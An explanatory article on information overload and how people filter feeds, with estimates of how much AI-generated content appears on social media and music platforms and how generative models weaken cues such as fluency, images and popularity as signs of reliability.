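# AI-generated content and information overload on social media: how filtering and limited attention affect the spread of manipulated messages

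## Information overload and how people cope with it

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process in the time available. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, in laboratories, offices, supermarkets and crowded cities, and Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* popularised the term in 1970. A social media feed can deliver more posts in an hour than a user would want to read in a day, and generative models, which produce text, images, audio and video on request, now remove most of the effort of making another post. The effects depend on how people handle the excess. They may see more misleading messages, get worse at recognising them, or trust everything a little less, and each of these can happen without the others.

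### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, explained information overload in economic terms in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He began with an example, quoted in *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), of neighbours who had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits at Easter. The rabbits bred, and a world full of rabbits is short of lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it. Simon's best-known line is therefore that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the longer quotation in *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), he adds that this creates a need to allocate attention among the sources competing for it.

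*Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), a later commentary, credits Simon with shifting the discussion from the supply of information to attention. A message that is free to send still takes each recipient some seconds, so what the sender spends is a poor guide to the total resources used. Simon concluded from this that a computer or a new department reduces the demands on other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A good spam filter does this, whereas a program that turns one sentence into twenty posts gives out more than it takes in.

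### When more information makes decisions worse

The standard definition of information overload comes from research on organisations. Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis reviewed that research in a 2003 working paper, *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, published in a journal in 2004 as *The Concept of Information Overload*. They searched a business database, found 548 articles and kept 97, from accounting, marketing, organisation science and information systems. In what they call the classic definition, overload occurs when information-processing requirements exceed information-processing capacity. Both can be expressed in time. For example, a reader who has ten minutes for posts that would take forty to read carefully is overloaded, even if the posts are good and the reader doesn't notice.

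Much of this literature is about how the quality of a person's decisions changes with the amount of information supplied. Researchers usually find an inverted U. People with very little information decide badly because they lack relevant facts, and each addition helps. Past some point, they no longer use further information in the decision, and it starts to make them lose track of priorities and struggle to recall what they read earlier. Eppler and Mengis trace the curve to work that Schroder, Driver and Streufert published in 1967.

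The inverted-U curve has had critics from early on. In the supermarket experiments of the 1970s, researchers gave shoppers varying numbers of brands to compare and counted how often they picked the one that best matched their stated preferences. J. Edward Russo and others objected that a shopper choosing at random is less likely to pick the best of twelve brands than the best of four, so a fall in correct choices need not mean that information did harm. Eppler and Mengis acknowledge the controversy but consider the curve confirmed in the end. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Information Load on Decision Quality*, Hahn, Lawson and Lee (1992) found the inverted U when people had to hurry, but without time pressure, more information kept improving their decisions. It therefore seems safest to apply the curve only to people in a hurry, which probably includes many people scrolling through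 a feed, even though they have no deadline.

Two refinements in the review are relevant to social media. The first is from Schroder and his co-authors, who held that people's capacity to handle information grows with their load, up to a point. The second is that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Ten novel, ambiguous or complex posts take more effort to process than ten familiar ones, so a feed can become more taxing without getting longer.

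### Coping strategies

A coping strategy is anything a person does to reduce overload. James G. Miller, an American psychiatrist and systems theorist, gave the earliest systematic list of these strategies in his 1960 article "Information Input Overload and Psychopathology". He argued that living systems of every size, from the nerve cell to the whole society, respond to rising input in the same way. Output first keeps pace with input, then levels off at the system's channel capacity, the highest rate at which it can pass information on, and finally falls towards zero. An experiment by Alluisi, Muller and Fitts (1957) shows this pattern on a small scale. As numerals appeared on a screen faster and faster, people made more mistakes, and the amount of information they conveyed levelled off and then declined.

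Miller's strategies, which he called adjustment processes, keep that decline gradual. He named seven.

| Strategy | What the person does | An example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves some inputs unprocessed | Scrolls past forty posts without reading them |
| Error | Processes an input wrongly | Takes a satirical headline for news |
| Queuing | Puts inputs off until a quieter moment | Saves a long article for the evening |
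| Filtering | Attends to some categories and drops the rest | Reads only what relatives have posted |
| Approximation | Responds in a rougher, less exact way | Gathers that "some bank is in trouble" and moves on |
| Multiple channels | Divides the input among several processors | Leaves national politics to a friend who follows it closely |
| Escape | Leaves the situation or cuts off the input | Closes the app |

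Error is an odd strategy to list, since nobody chooses it, but Miller included it because a system that tolerates mistakes can work faster than one that stops to correct them. His borrowing from communication engineering also has a weakness. Engineers can state a cable's capacity in bits per second, but a person's capacity changes with practice. In one experiment, people at first reacted more slowly when any of four lights might come on than when only two might, but the difference disappeared with enough training. The seven strategies do not depend on the ideas he borrowed from engineering and have outlasted them.

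Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, applied the idea of overload to city life in his essay "The Experience of Living in Cities," published in *Science* in 1970. According to *The Psychological Interface between Individuals and the City*, he took the notion of surplus input from electrical engineering and computer science. *The "Walkman Effect"* (2025) notes that he also cited the sociologist Georg Simmel, who had written in 1903 about city dwellers conserving their mental energy amid so many strangers.

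*Notes from a reading of Milgram's "the experience of living in cities"* summarises Milgram's adaptations, which begin much like Miller's. City people give less time to each input, as when a social media user reads only the first line of a post, and they disregard low-priority inputs, as when a user skips every post about sport. Other adaptations are more social. People redraw the boundaries of a transaction to shift the burden to the other party; online, someone replies "source?" to a claim and leaves the poster to find one. They block inputs in advance by wearing an unfriendly face on the pavement or closing their direct messages to strangers. They weaken the inputs they let in, for instance by muting a group's notifications while remaining a member. They rely on specialised institutions to absorb inputs for them, much as a reader might wait for a fact-checking organisation to deal with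 a rumour. They also disregard the needs of people who do not matter to them, which in a feed means scrolling past a stranger's appeal for help. Coping in these ways can harm other people, since an ignored stranger's message may have been urgent and true.

In a 2007 article, "Filtering and Withdrawing", the Finnish information scientist Reijo Savolainen described two broad strategies for coping with information overload. He had interviewed twenty environmental activists about how they followed daily events through the media. Some weeded out useless material, especially online. Others felt bombarded and kept the number of sources they used each day to a minimum. The sample was too small and narrow to show how common either strategy is, but the distinction is useful. Filtering means using simple cues to choose which messages to attend to, without examining each one. A user might stop for a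 familiar name or a striking picture and pass over the rest. Withdrawal means reducing exposure by avoiding news, following fewer sources or leaving a feed, sometimes for only a few days. People who filter depend on the cues being reliable, while those who withdraw avoid that dependence but miss accurate messages along with false ones.

### Measured load and perceived overload

Researchers identify information overload in two ways. They can count what a person receives, for example in posts per hour, and look for signs that the person has stopped keeping up, or they can ask the person directly. Eppler and Mengis note the same division in management research, where some researchers try to measure overload objectively and others treat stress, confusion and low motivation as its signs.

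*Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) provides the most detailed count, based on 318 million tweets from 5.7 million active Twitter users between July and September 2009. Twitter then showed the newest posts first, so the researchers could reconstruct what each user's feed contained at any moment. Half the users received fewer than 50 tweets a day, and a tenth received more than 500. Up to about 30 tweets an hour, the chance that a user forwarded any given tweet stayed roughly constant. Above that rate, it fell in proportion to the inflow raised to the power −0.65, so doubling the inflow cut the chance by a little over a third but still increased the total number of tweets forwarded by about a quarter. Overloaded users also took longer to forward tweets, and the set of sources they forwarded from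 barely grew as they followed more people.

Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the threshold as a rough limit on processing capacity. This is an inference, because they could see when people forwarded tweets but not when they read them. People who follow a thousand accounts may also differ in taste from people who follow fifty. The figure of 30 an hour doesn't apply to a feed sorted by an algorithm, which never shows users much of what arrives.

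Surveys seem to conflict with the Twitter data, in which the most active and popular users were often the ones above the limit. Bontcheva, Gorrell and Wessels (2013), in *Social Media and Information Overload*, found that users with more connections reported less overload, although they must have received more posts. People's engagement with a medium explained the feeling better than the amount they received from it. Both results can be true, since people who enjoy a feed may follow more accounts, skim without regret and never think of themselves as overloaded. Similarly, in an early test of Milgram's theory, *A Test of the Urban Overload Hypothesis*, McCauley (1970) found that residents of cities and towns alike reported little feeling of overload. Either the theory was wrong or people adapted so well that they never felt overloaded, and asking them how they feel cannot show which.

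Perceived overload is still associated with how people behave on social media and beyond it. *Too much social media?* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), a questionnaire study of 659 users, linked overload to fatigue, and fatigue to lurking (reading without posting). *The bright side of social media information overload for anti-COVID-19 behaviors* (Meng, Zhong and Cao, 2025) summarises a Korean survey of 627 people in which those who felt more overloaded relied more on mental shortcuts and processed information less carefully. The paper's own survey of 242 people in China suggests a benefit, as people who felt more overloaded by pandemic information also felt more responsible for preventing infection. All of these are associations between questionnaire answers, so fatigue may come before perceived overload if tired people describe an ordinary feed as too much.

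### AI-generated content, manipulated messages and judgement

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mainly by a generative model, whether true or false. A manipulated message is one that someone has made or altered to mislead, with or without AI. The two categories only partly overlap. A flood warning that a model has correctly translated into Vietnamese is AI-generated but not manipulated. A genuine photograph of an old riot, reposted as if it were from this morning, is manipulated but involves no AI. A fake recording that uses a candidate's cloned voice to announce their withdrawal from an election is both. The number of AI-generated posts therefore does not measure the amount of deception, and a tool that detected every synthetic image would still miss the riot photograph.

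People's judgements of messages depend on both discernment, which is how well they separate true items from false ones, and response bias, which is a general tendency to believe or disbelieve items. Suppose a reader sees five true headlines and five false ones, and believes four of the true and one of the false. After a month of stories about deepfakes, the reader sees ten similar headlines and believes three of the true and none of the false. The reader now believes fewer false headlines, but the gap between true and false headlines believed is still three. Discernment has not improved, and the reader has become less willing to believe headlines in general. Researchers who test people only on false items cannot distinguish this change from better judgement.

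*How online misinformation works* (2025) cites evidence that people are generally good at distinguishing fake news from genuine news, and that digital technologies have also helped accurate information spread. A heavy volume of content could still erode people's ability to spot fake news or leave them too little time to use it.

### Epistemic flooding

Philosophers call this condition epistemic flooding. Glenn Anderau's "Fake News and Epistemic Flooding" (2023) applies the term to people whose environment regularly exposes them to more information and evidence than they can diligently process. Because the standard is diligence, the concept concerns what people owe to the evidence as well as what they can cope with. People can be flooded even by material that is entirely true. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) use the term for the move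 from a few broadcasters and newspapers to an oversupply that each person has to sort alone, and they point out that contradictions are hard to spot in such a volume. Keith Raymond Harris's *Real Fakes* (2022) addresses a related problem, how closely counterfeit news, photographs and people resemble authentic ones. "Flooding" without the adjective means deliberately raising the exposure of one's own content by posting in volume or inflating its apparent popularity. *'Flooding' using disinformation* uses the word more narrowly, for putting out many claims that conflict with an accurate one, and often with each other, until the whole subject looks unsettled.

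### The path of a message

Posts on social media may come from ordinary users or from inauthentic accounts, which people run to mislead others about who is speaking. Most posts reach few people. A platform's feed ranking automatically chooses which posts a user sees and in what order, and *Information Overload in Group Communication* (2016) describes such ranking as the platforms' own answer to overload. Because of ranking, the fraction of posts that are of a given kind can differ widely from that kind's exposure share, which is its fraction of the posts users see.

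Once a message appears on the screen, the user filters it, and most messages get no further. A user who notices the message may judge whether it is true, though people often react to a post without considering this. The user may then share it, sometimes without opening its link. Each share puts the message into other people's feeds, where it again competes for attention with everything else they have received. Whether it spreads across the network depends on how often people notice it and share it again.

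## How much AI-generated content is posted and how much is seen

Most of the recent figures for the amount of AI-generated content on social media come from companies that sell AI-detection software. Two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, offer browser extensions that label posts in a user's feed that look machine-written. In 2026 both companies published counts based on the posts their users had scrolled past.

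### Counts from browser extensions

404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes how Pangram collected roughly a million posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit in about two months by asking users of its extension to share their results. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Pangram's model classified 13.8% of the posts as AI-generated. About a third of all the posts came from LinkedIn, as did 62% of those it classified as AI-generated.

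The 41% figure for LinkedIn that made headlines covers only posts of more than 250 words. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports this correctly in the text, but the summary at the top of the article applies the figure to all LinkedIn posts. The rate was 30% for LinkedIn posts of 50 to 250 words, according to a Pangram table reproduced by The Decoder. Pangram excluded anything shorter because its model can't reliably classify so little text.

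*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that users of GPTZero's extension scanned 43 million distinct posts on nine sites between February and October. The headline share of AI-generated posts, 18%, covers only those scanned from July onwards on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit.

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, July–October |
|---|---|---|---|
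| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

GPTZero's 42% for LinkedIn includes shorter posts, whereas Pangram's 41% covers only long ones. Pangram's rate for LinkedIn posts of all lengths must lie between 30% and 41%, so GPTZero found somewhat more AI text there. The two companies rank the platforms they both cover in the same order, and both found more AI text among longer posts, although Substack was an exception in Pangram's data. The share also varied by type of post. On Reddit, 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion were AI-generated, whereas people had written 98% of the replies, which made up 72% of what Pangram scanned there.

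People who install an AI detector are not typical users. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that its figures are probably a lower bound, since such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. The figures could instead be too high if many of these people work in technology or marketing and follow accounts that use AI heavily. The combined figures of 13.8% and 18% also depend on how these users divide their time between platforms, and would fall if they spent more of it on Reddit.

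Both companies also counted each post once, however many of their users saw it, so a post seen by a thousand extension users has the same weight as a post seen by one. The results are closer to what people see than a count of everything posted would be, but they aren't quite exposure shares, which would count every view.

Pangram and GPTZero benefit commercially if people worry about AI text. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram raised nine million dollars in July and has deals with Substack and with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. A 404 Media reporter disclosed that Pangram had once advertised on the site. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the companies chose which posts to count and which result to put in the headline. Researchers at Rutgers University are recruiting participants and recording the posts in their X and LinkedIn feeds, according to the Chrome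 Web Store's *Social AI Feed Detector* page. This avoids relying on people who went looking for a detector, but the researchers still use Pangram's model to classify the posts.

### Detector error

A detector can wrongly flag human text (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). False positives matter most where AI text is rare. Pangram flagged 3% of the shorter Reddit posts, or 30 in every 1,000. If its model wrongly flagged one human post in 100, about ten of those 30 flags would be mistakes. At the company's estimate of one in 10,000, about one flag in 300 would be a mistake. A 2025 University of Chicago study quoted in Columbia Journalism Review found almost no errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages.

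Freely available detectors can do much worse. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, an open model that Pangram helped to develop. EditLens put 23.2% of them in its highest class, for AI-generated text. It also put 6.6% of 109,355 posts from before the release of ChatGPT in that class, and practically all of these were false positives.

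This second result allows a rough correction. Let p be the true share of AI-generated posts, and suppose that EditLens catches all of them and also flags 6.6% of the rest. Then 0.232 = p + 0.066 × (1 − p), so p is about 18%. If EditLens misses one AI-generated post in ten, p rises to about 20%. Both estimates assume that people's own writing on LinkedIn hasn't changed since 2022 in ways that confuse the detector. They also exclude posts that a person wrote and a model then polished, many of which probably fall into the two middle classes.

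Estimates can depend as much on whose posts are sampled as on the detector. Originality.ai, another detection company, classed 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as likely AI, but its sample of 3,368 posts came from 99 influential profiles. Influential users may post more often than most and have more reason to automate.

### New accounts on TikTok and YouTube

Kapwing, which sells online video-editing software, tried another method. For Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, its staff opened a new TikTok account in 2026 and watched the first 500 videos in the feed. They judged 294 of them, or 59%, to be "AI slop", a common name for careless, low-quality AI-generated content. An earlier test with a new YouTube account had found 104 in 500 Shorts, or 21%. (One heading in the report gives the TikTok figure as one in three, which doesn't match the count.)

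This method measures exposure directly because it counts what the platform showed. It doesn't rely on software detectors, but it can still produce errors. Kapwing counted videos with obviously AI-generated pictures, as well as low-quality compilations with clearly artificial scripts and voice-overs. Its staff would have missed convincing fakes and left out carefully made AI animations, and another viewer might classify some videos differently.

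The larger weakness is that each percentage comes from one account. The 500 videos were consecutive choices by one ranking system, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points either way, doesn't apply. TikTok uses location and language to fill a new user's feed, and a second account in another country might have received a very different mixture. Most TikTok users also have a long history of likes and follows, so a new user's feed is a poor guide to theirs.

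The share of slop also varies widely by subject. Kapwing checked another 10,742 videos from popular hashtag pages and found that slop made up 57.4% of those for children, 33.8% of those about health and 1.3% of those about fashion. People had made only three of the 100 videos checked under #cartoonkids.

### Academic estimates

Academic estimates for social media are mostly older and lower. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI text on Reddit, cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated. The share was probably higher by the end of that period, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The study also cites estimates that AI-generated articles made up roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, and that under 0.5% of posts with images up to late 2023 contained AI images.

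Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026, 24% of pages across the web contained text that AI had written or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 with two detectors. They estimated the detectors' error rates from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT, then adjusted their results for false positives and false negatives.

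*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Both teams used Pangram's open model, so the detection technology can't explain much of the gap between their results. Pew didn't adjust for pages that the detector missed. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, Pew's share was over a third. The share for all pages is lower because it includes older pages written by people that are still online.

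Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, which include small business and personal sites. They measured how central a site is by its PageRank, which can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend there. Such a person would see AI text less often than the overall figure of 24% suggests.

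### How feed ranking separates posting from exposure

On social media, a platform's ranking system has more direct control over what people see. Suppose a platform blocks some automated material, leaving 1,000 new posts that could reach a user one morning, half of them AI-generated. LinkedIn, for example, stops hundreds of thousands of automated comments every day, according to an executive quoted in Fortune (2026).

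The ranking system typically retrieves a few hundred candidates from the 1,000 posts, including posts from accounts the user follows and posts similar to those the user has enjoyed before. It then scores each candidate, usually by predicting how likely the user is to watch, like or comment. The platform may adjust the scores, for example by penalizing suspected AI text. The system sorts the candidates by score, and the user views the top 50. Half of the original posts were AI-generated, but the exposure share is 10% if five of the 50 viewed posts are AI-generated and 60% if 30 are. The user's reactions influence the next set of scores, so a small early advantage can grow.

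A short formula relates the two shares. Let *s* be the AI share of posts, and let *r* be the average number of views of an AI item divided by the average for a human-made one. If each human-made post gets one unit of views, each AI post gets *r* units. Out of every 100 posts, the AI ones then collect 100·*s*·*r* units and the human-made ones 100·(1 − *s*). The exposure share *v* is the AI part of the total:

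*v* = *s*·*r* / (*s*·*r* + 1 − *s*)

When *r* is 1, AI items get as many views as others and *v* equals *s*. If half of all posts are AI-generated and each gets half as many views as a human-made post, *v* is a third. If each gets twice as many, *v* is two thirds. Anyone who knows *s* and *v* can calculate *r* = *v*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *v*)).

### Music on Deezer

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October press release from the French music streaming service Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. If *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.02, *r* is about 0.02, so an AI track would get around a fiftieth of the streams of a human-made one. Across the 1–3% range, *r* is between 0.01 and 0.03.

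This value is too low as a comparison of individual tracks, because people also stream older songs, and AI tracks make up a smaller share of those than of today's uploads. If AI tracks were a fifth of everything available on Deezer, *r* would be about 0.08, four times as high.

The small share of streams that AI-generated tracks receive is also a poor guide to what listeners would choose. Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason the share is small. Deezer sells its detector to other businesses and has an interest in that explanation. The policy must have some effect, but the figures can't separate that effect from a lack of interest among listeners.

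Many of the streams didn't come from listeners. Deezer classed up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, against 8% across its catalogue. If those rates still held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 15% of AI tracks' 2% share, or 0.3% of all streams. That is about 0.33% of genuine streams, so *r* would fall to roughly 0.003.

AI-generated music can reach many people even when it makes up a tiny share of listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought from other services. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If only one saved track in 500 were AI-generated, someone with 400 saved tracks would have about a 55% chance of having at least one.

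If AI uploads continue to grow, their share of exposure will stay small only if *r* keeps falling. With *r* fixed at 0.02, AI tracks would receive 15% of exposure if they made up 90% of the available tracks, and 66% if they made up 99%.

### TikTok and LinkedIn

TikTok's ranking system showed AI slop to a new user who hadn't asked for it, whereas Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. This doesn't show that TikTok favours slop over other videos. Kapwing measured *v*, at 0.59 for one account, but nobody can calculate *r* without knowing *s*, the share of available videos that are slop. The ranking would give slop a large advantage (*r* = 3.3) if three in ten available videos were slop, but a disadvantage (*r* = 0.6) if seven in ten were. Kapwing suggests that the explanation may simply be how much slop there is on TikTok, and notes that the platform had labelled 1.3 billion videos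 as AI-generated by November 2025.

Wu and colleagues' 23% for *s* and Pangram's 30–41% for *v* are a poor basis for estimating *r* on LinkedIn, because the detectors differ, the posts come from different months, and AI use was rising in between. Together they would put *r* between 1.4 and 2.3. Wu and colleagues' comparison of posts by the same author is a better clue. Each increase of 0.1 on their 0-to-1 scale of AI involvement was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Longer text and fewer links statistically accounted for most of the difference. Authors may also be more likely to use AI on posts they care more about. If views follow reactions, *r* for posts by the same author is close to 1 or slightly above it, far from the value on Deezer.

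### Whether demand limits misinformation

Not all AI-generated content is misleading, and producing more misleading content does not necessarily increase its audience. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Additional misinformation would spread further only if misinformation were scarce, or if many people wanted more than they could find. The paper argues that neither is true. False stories are already plentiful and free, and most go unnoticed. People who want them care more about the broad narrative than the details, so the existing stories are enough for them.

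Their evidence is that the average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. People in that group have no special access to it, but they tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find almost everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Their other point is that AI does not increase the limited number of things people can attend to.

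They make a similar case about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see improved fakes. AI can also make reliable news more appealing, and because misinformation is so much rarer, its appeal would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Part of this case is now out of date. In 2023 they called it unproven that AI would write more persuasive personalised messages. Wu and colleagues cite later research in which language models wrote more persuasive texts than people did, although such texts can still only persuade people who see them.

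If we apply the formula to misinformation instead of AI-generated content, the argument predicts that *r* falls as *s* rises. For example, if misinformation grows from 10% to 50% of posts, *r* has to drop from about 0.09 to 0.01 for misinformation's share of views to stay at 1%.

Finite attention doesn't guarantee such a drop, because it limits how many posts a person sees but not which ones. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day could see 20 AI-generated ones or 120. The argument made by Simon and his co-authors therefore depends on their claim about demand, which is most convincing when people search for information or go to a site they know. Kapwing's new TikTok account had expressed no preferences, and more than half of what it received was slop, so people can evidently be shown a lot that they never looked for. However, Kapwing did not count how many of the videos were false, and watching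 a video for a few seconds is weak evidence that someone wanted it and weaker evidence that they believed it.

AI-generated posts on LinkedIn have found an audience, which is evidence that extra content does not always go unseen. But few of these posts seem to be political. Wu and colleagues classed 1.6% of posts as about politics among the fifth of authors who used AI most, compared with 5.9% among the fifth who used it least. The heavier users wrote more about jobs, science and technology. A large rise in AI-generated posts can therefore leave the amount of political misinformation largely unchanged.

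Deezer's figures allow a rough test over time. In September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, AI tracks were 28% of daily uploads and about 0.5% of streams, which gives an *r* of 0.013. By October 2026, *r* had risen to about 0.02, although it should have fallen if demand were fixed. But AI tracks had been accumulating in the catalogue, which would raise their share of streams even if each one did no better than before, and fraud inflates both figures. Evidence from listeners fits the demand argument better. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) cites a report by the research company Luminate that interest in AI music declined between May and November, and reports no lasting rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

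The fraud on Deezer also bears on the essay's claim that the main obstacle for people who spread misinformation is reaching an audience, not producing content. Automation can make both easier. Fraudsters on Deezer generate fake streams for their tracks, and LinkedIn says it prevented billions of automated attempts to post or spread material within a couple of months, though it can count only the attempts it catches. How hard it is to reach people therefore depends partly on platforms' defenses, which have little to do with what audiences want.

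Elections offer evidence about misinformation itself. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This supports the demand argument for that year, mainly in the wealthy democracies from which the 2023 essay drew its evidence. The supply of AI-generated content has grown since then. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of webpages with AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. That rate implies a share of about 11% at the end of 2024, less than half the August 2026 level.

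## Filtering and withdrawal in feeds that contain AI-generated content

The simple cues that people use to filter a feed help only if reliable posts have them more often than misleading ones. Suppose half the posts in a feed are reliable, and 80% of the reliable posts are well written, compared with 20% of the misleading ones. Four in five of the well-written posts are then reliable. If a free tool raises the figure for misleading posts to 80%, only half of the well-written posts will be reliable, the same as in the feed as a whole. In general, seeing the cue multiplies the odds that a post is reliable by *h*/*m*, where *h* is the fraction of reliable posts that have it and *m* is the fraction of misleading posts that do.

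For many cues, *m* stayed low because they took effort or money to produce. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) draws on signalling theory, which studies how observers infer qualities they can't see directly. The theory distinguishes conventional signals, which stay reliable only if other people punish misuse, from handicap signals, which take so much effort or money to produce that deception isn't worthwhile. Generative models let people produce some handicap signals with almost no effort or money.

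### Fluent writing and realistic images

Fluent writing saves readers effort because it is easy to read and because they take it as a sign of an educated, careful author. That inference was reasonable when people had to compose every sentence themselves. A fraudster sending thousands of messages could seldom pay an editor, and spelling mistakes often gave the fraud away. Language models now write correct prose for careful and careless authors alike, so fluency loses most of its value as a cue. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that LinkedIn is replacing its own AI tool for editing users' drafts, "enhance your post", with one that proofreads.

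Readers could skip anything that sounds like a language model. They would avoid some spam, but they would also miss posts by people who write in a second language and use a model to correct their grammar. Authors already lose trust when they admit to such help. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary.

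Photographs saved even more effort, since a glance could settle whether something had happened. Faking one convincingly took staging or skilled editing, so few people did it for an ordinary post. That protection has largely gone. In an experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), thousands of German newspaper readers looked at pairs of news pictures and tried to pick out the AI-generated one. They answered 28% of the questions correctly, when guessing among the four possible answers would have produced about 25%.

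People still look for visible flaws. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop and found that users identified it mainly by merged bodies, distorted faces and garbled text, such as a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit". These users could complain only about images they had recognised, so the study can't show how many they missed. Of the roughly 30 participants in LeeYouk and Karahalios's study, 27 recognised an AI image with conspicuous flaws, 15 recognised a realistic picture of a person and nine recognised a satellite image. Looking for flaws therefore removes careless fakes but leaves careful ones, which may seem more authentic because people found no flaws in them.

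Easily made AI images also make genuine images less persuasive. A politician caught on video can say that the recording looks like AI, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. LeeYouk and Karahalios add that spectacular synthetic pictures of war and disaster may raise people's expectations, so that real photographs of destruction seem too ordinary to matter.

### Popularity and agreement

Users can use like and share counts to decide which posts deserve their attention. If 5,000 people have approved of a post, a user can hope that some of them read it properly. But these counts were poor evidence of accuracy even before language models. Each like once took a person a moment, and most people had one account, but sellers of fake likes had long undermined this. Early likes also attract later ones. In a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, a single artificial upvote on a comment made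 later voters more favourable to it.

AI-generated content has made comments weaker evidence that people have read a post. A hundred comments that referred to a post's details used to be evidence of this, because a fraudster had to hire writers to fake them. A model can now produce them for almost nothing. This may be why platforms put so much effort into blocking automated comments, but readers see only the ones that get through.

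Agreement among several sources is a stronger cue in principle. Suppose each of three sources is wrong about one claim in five. If they reach a claim independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, it is still 20%. Readers seldom check for independence, but identical sentences used to reveal copying because rewording took work. A model can now turn one claim into twenty differently worded posts in a minute. Independence can also fail without deceit, as when twenty users ask the same model the same question and all post its mistake. Agreement remains useful if the reader knows who the sources are and how they found out, but learning this takes the effort that the cue was supposed to save.

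### Friends and known sources

A friend's endorsement is harder to fake. The friend has chosen the item, knows something about the recipient's interests and may be embarrassed if it turns out to be false. *Impact of Social Media News Overload on Social Media News Avoidance* (Tian, 2022) cites research in which users relied more on articles their friends had shared than on news companies. Messing and Westwood's 2014 experiment also found that endorsements affected people's choice of online news more than a source's partisan reputation did.

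AI doesn't make it much easier to get into someone's circle of friends, except through impersonation. But friends rely on the same degraded cues as everyone else, and many share links without opening them. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed one social media user who described how hard it was to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage. The parent's endorsement was sincere and still shows the family what the parent found interesting, but it is weaker evidence that the footage is real than it would have been when fakes were easier to spot.

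A known source saves the most effort, because a reader can judge a newspaper or a specialist once and apply that judgment to hundreds of posts. The cue is informative because a reputation takes years to build and the owner can lose it. The ease of generating text does little to change this. Anyone can have a model write a report in the style of Reuters, but publishing it from Reuters' account requires access to the account, which suggests that source identity is much harder to fake than fluency.

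The comparison holds only for an identity the reader already knows and can authenticate. A stranger's apparent credentials, such as a portrait, a job title and two years of sensible posts, are now as easy to produce as fluent prose. Screenshots are another weak point, since an invented headline under a newspaper's logo can circulate without anyone visiting the newspaper's site. When the link-sharing site Digg launched a trial, no account had a history. Rogelberg reports that automated accounts arrived within hours, and that the company shut its app in March 2026 and laid off staff. LinkedIn is extending verification of profiles and company pages, which makes some identities easier to authenticate but doesn't show that their owners are truthful.

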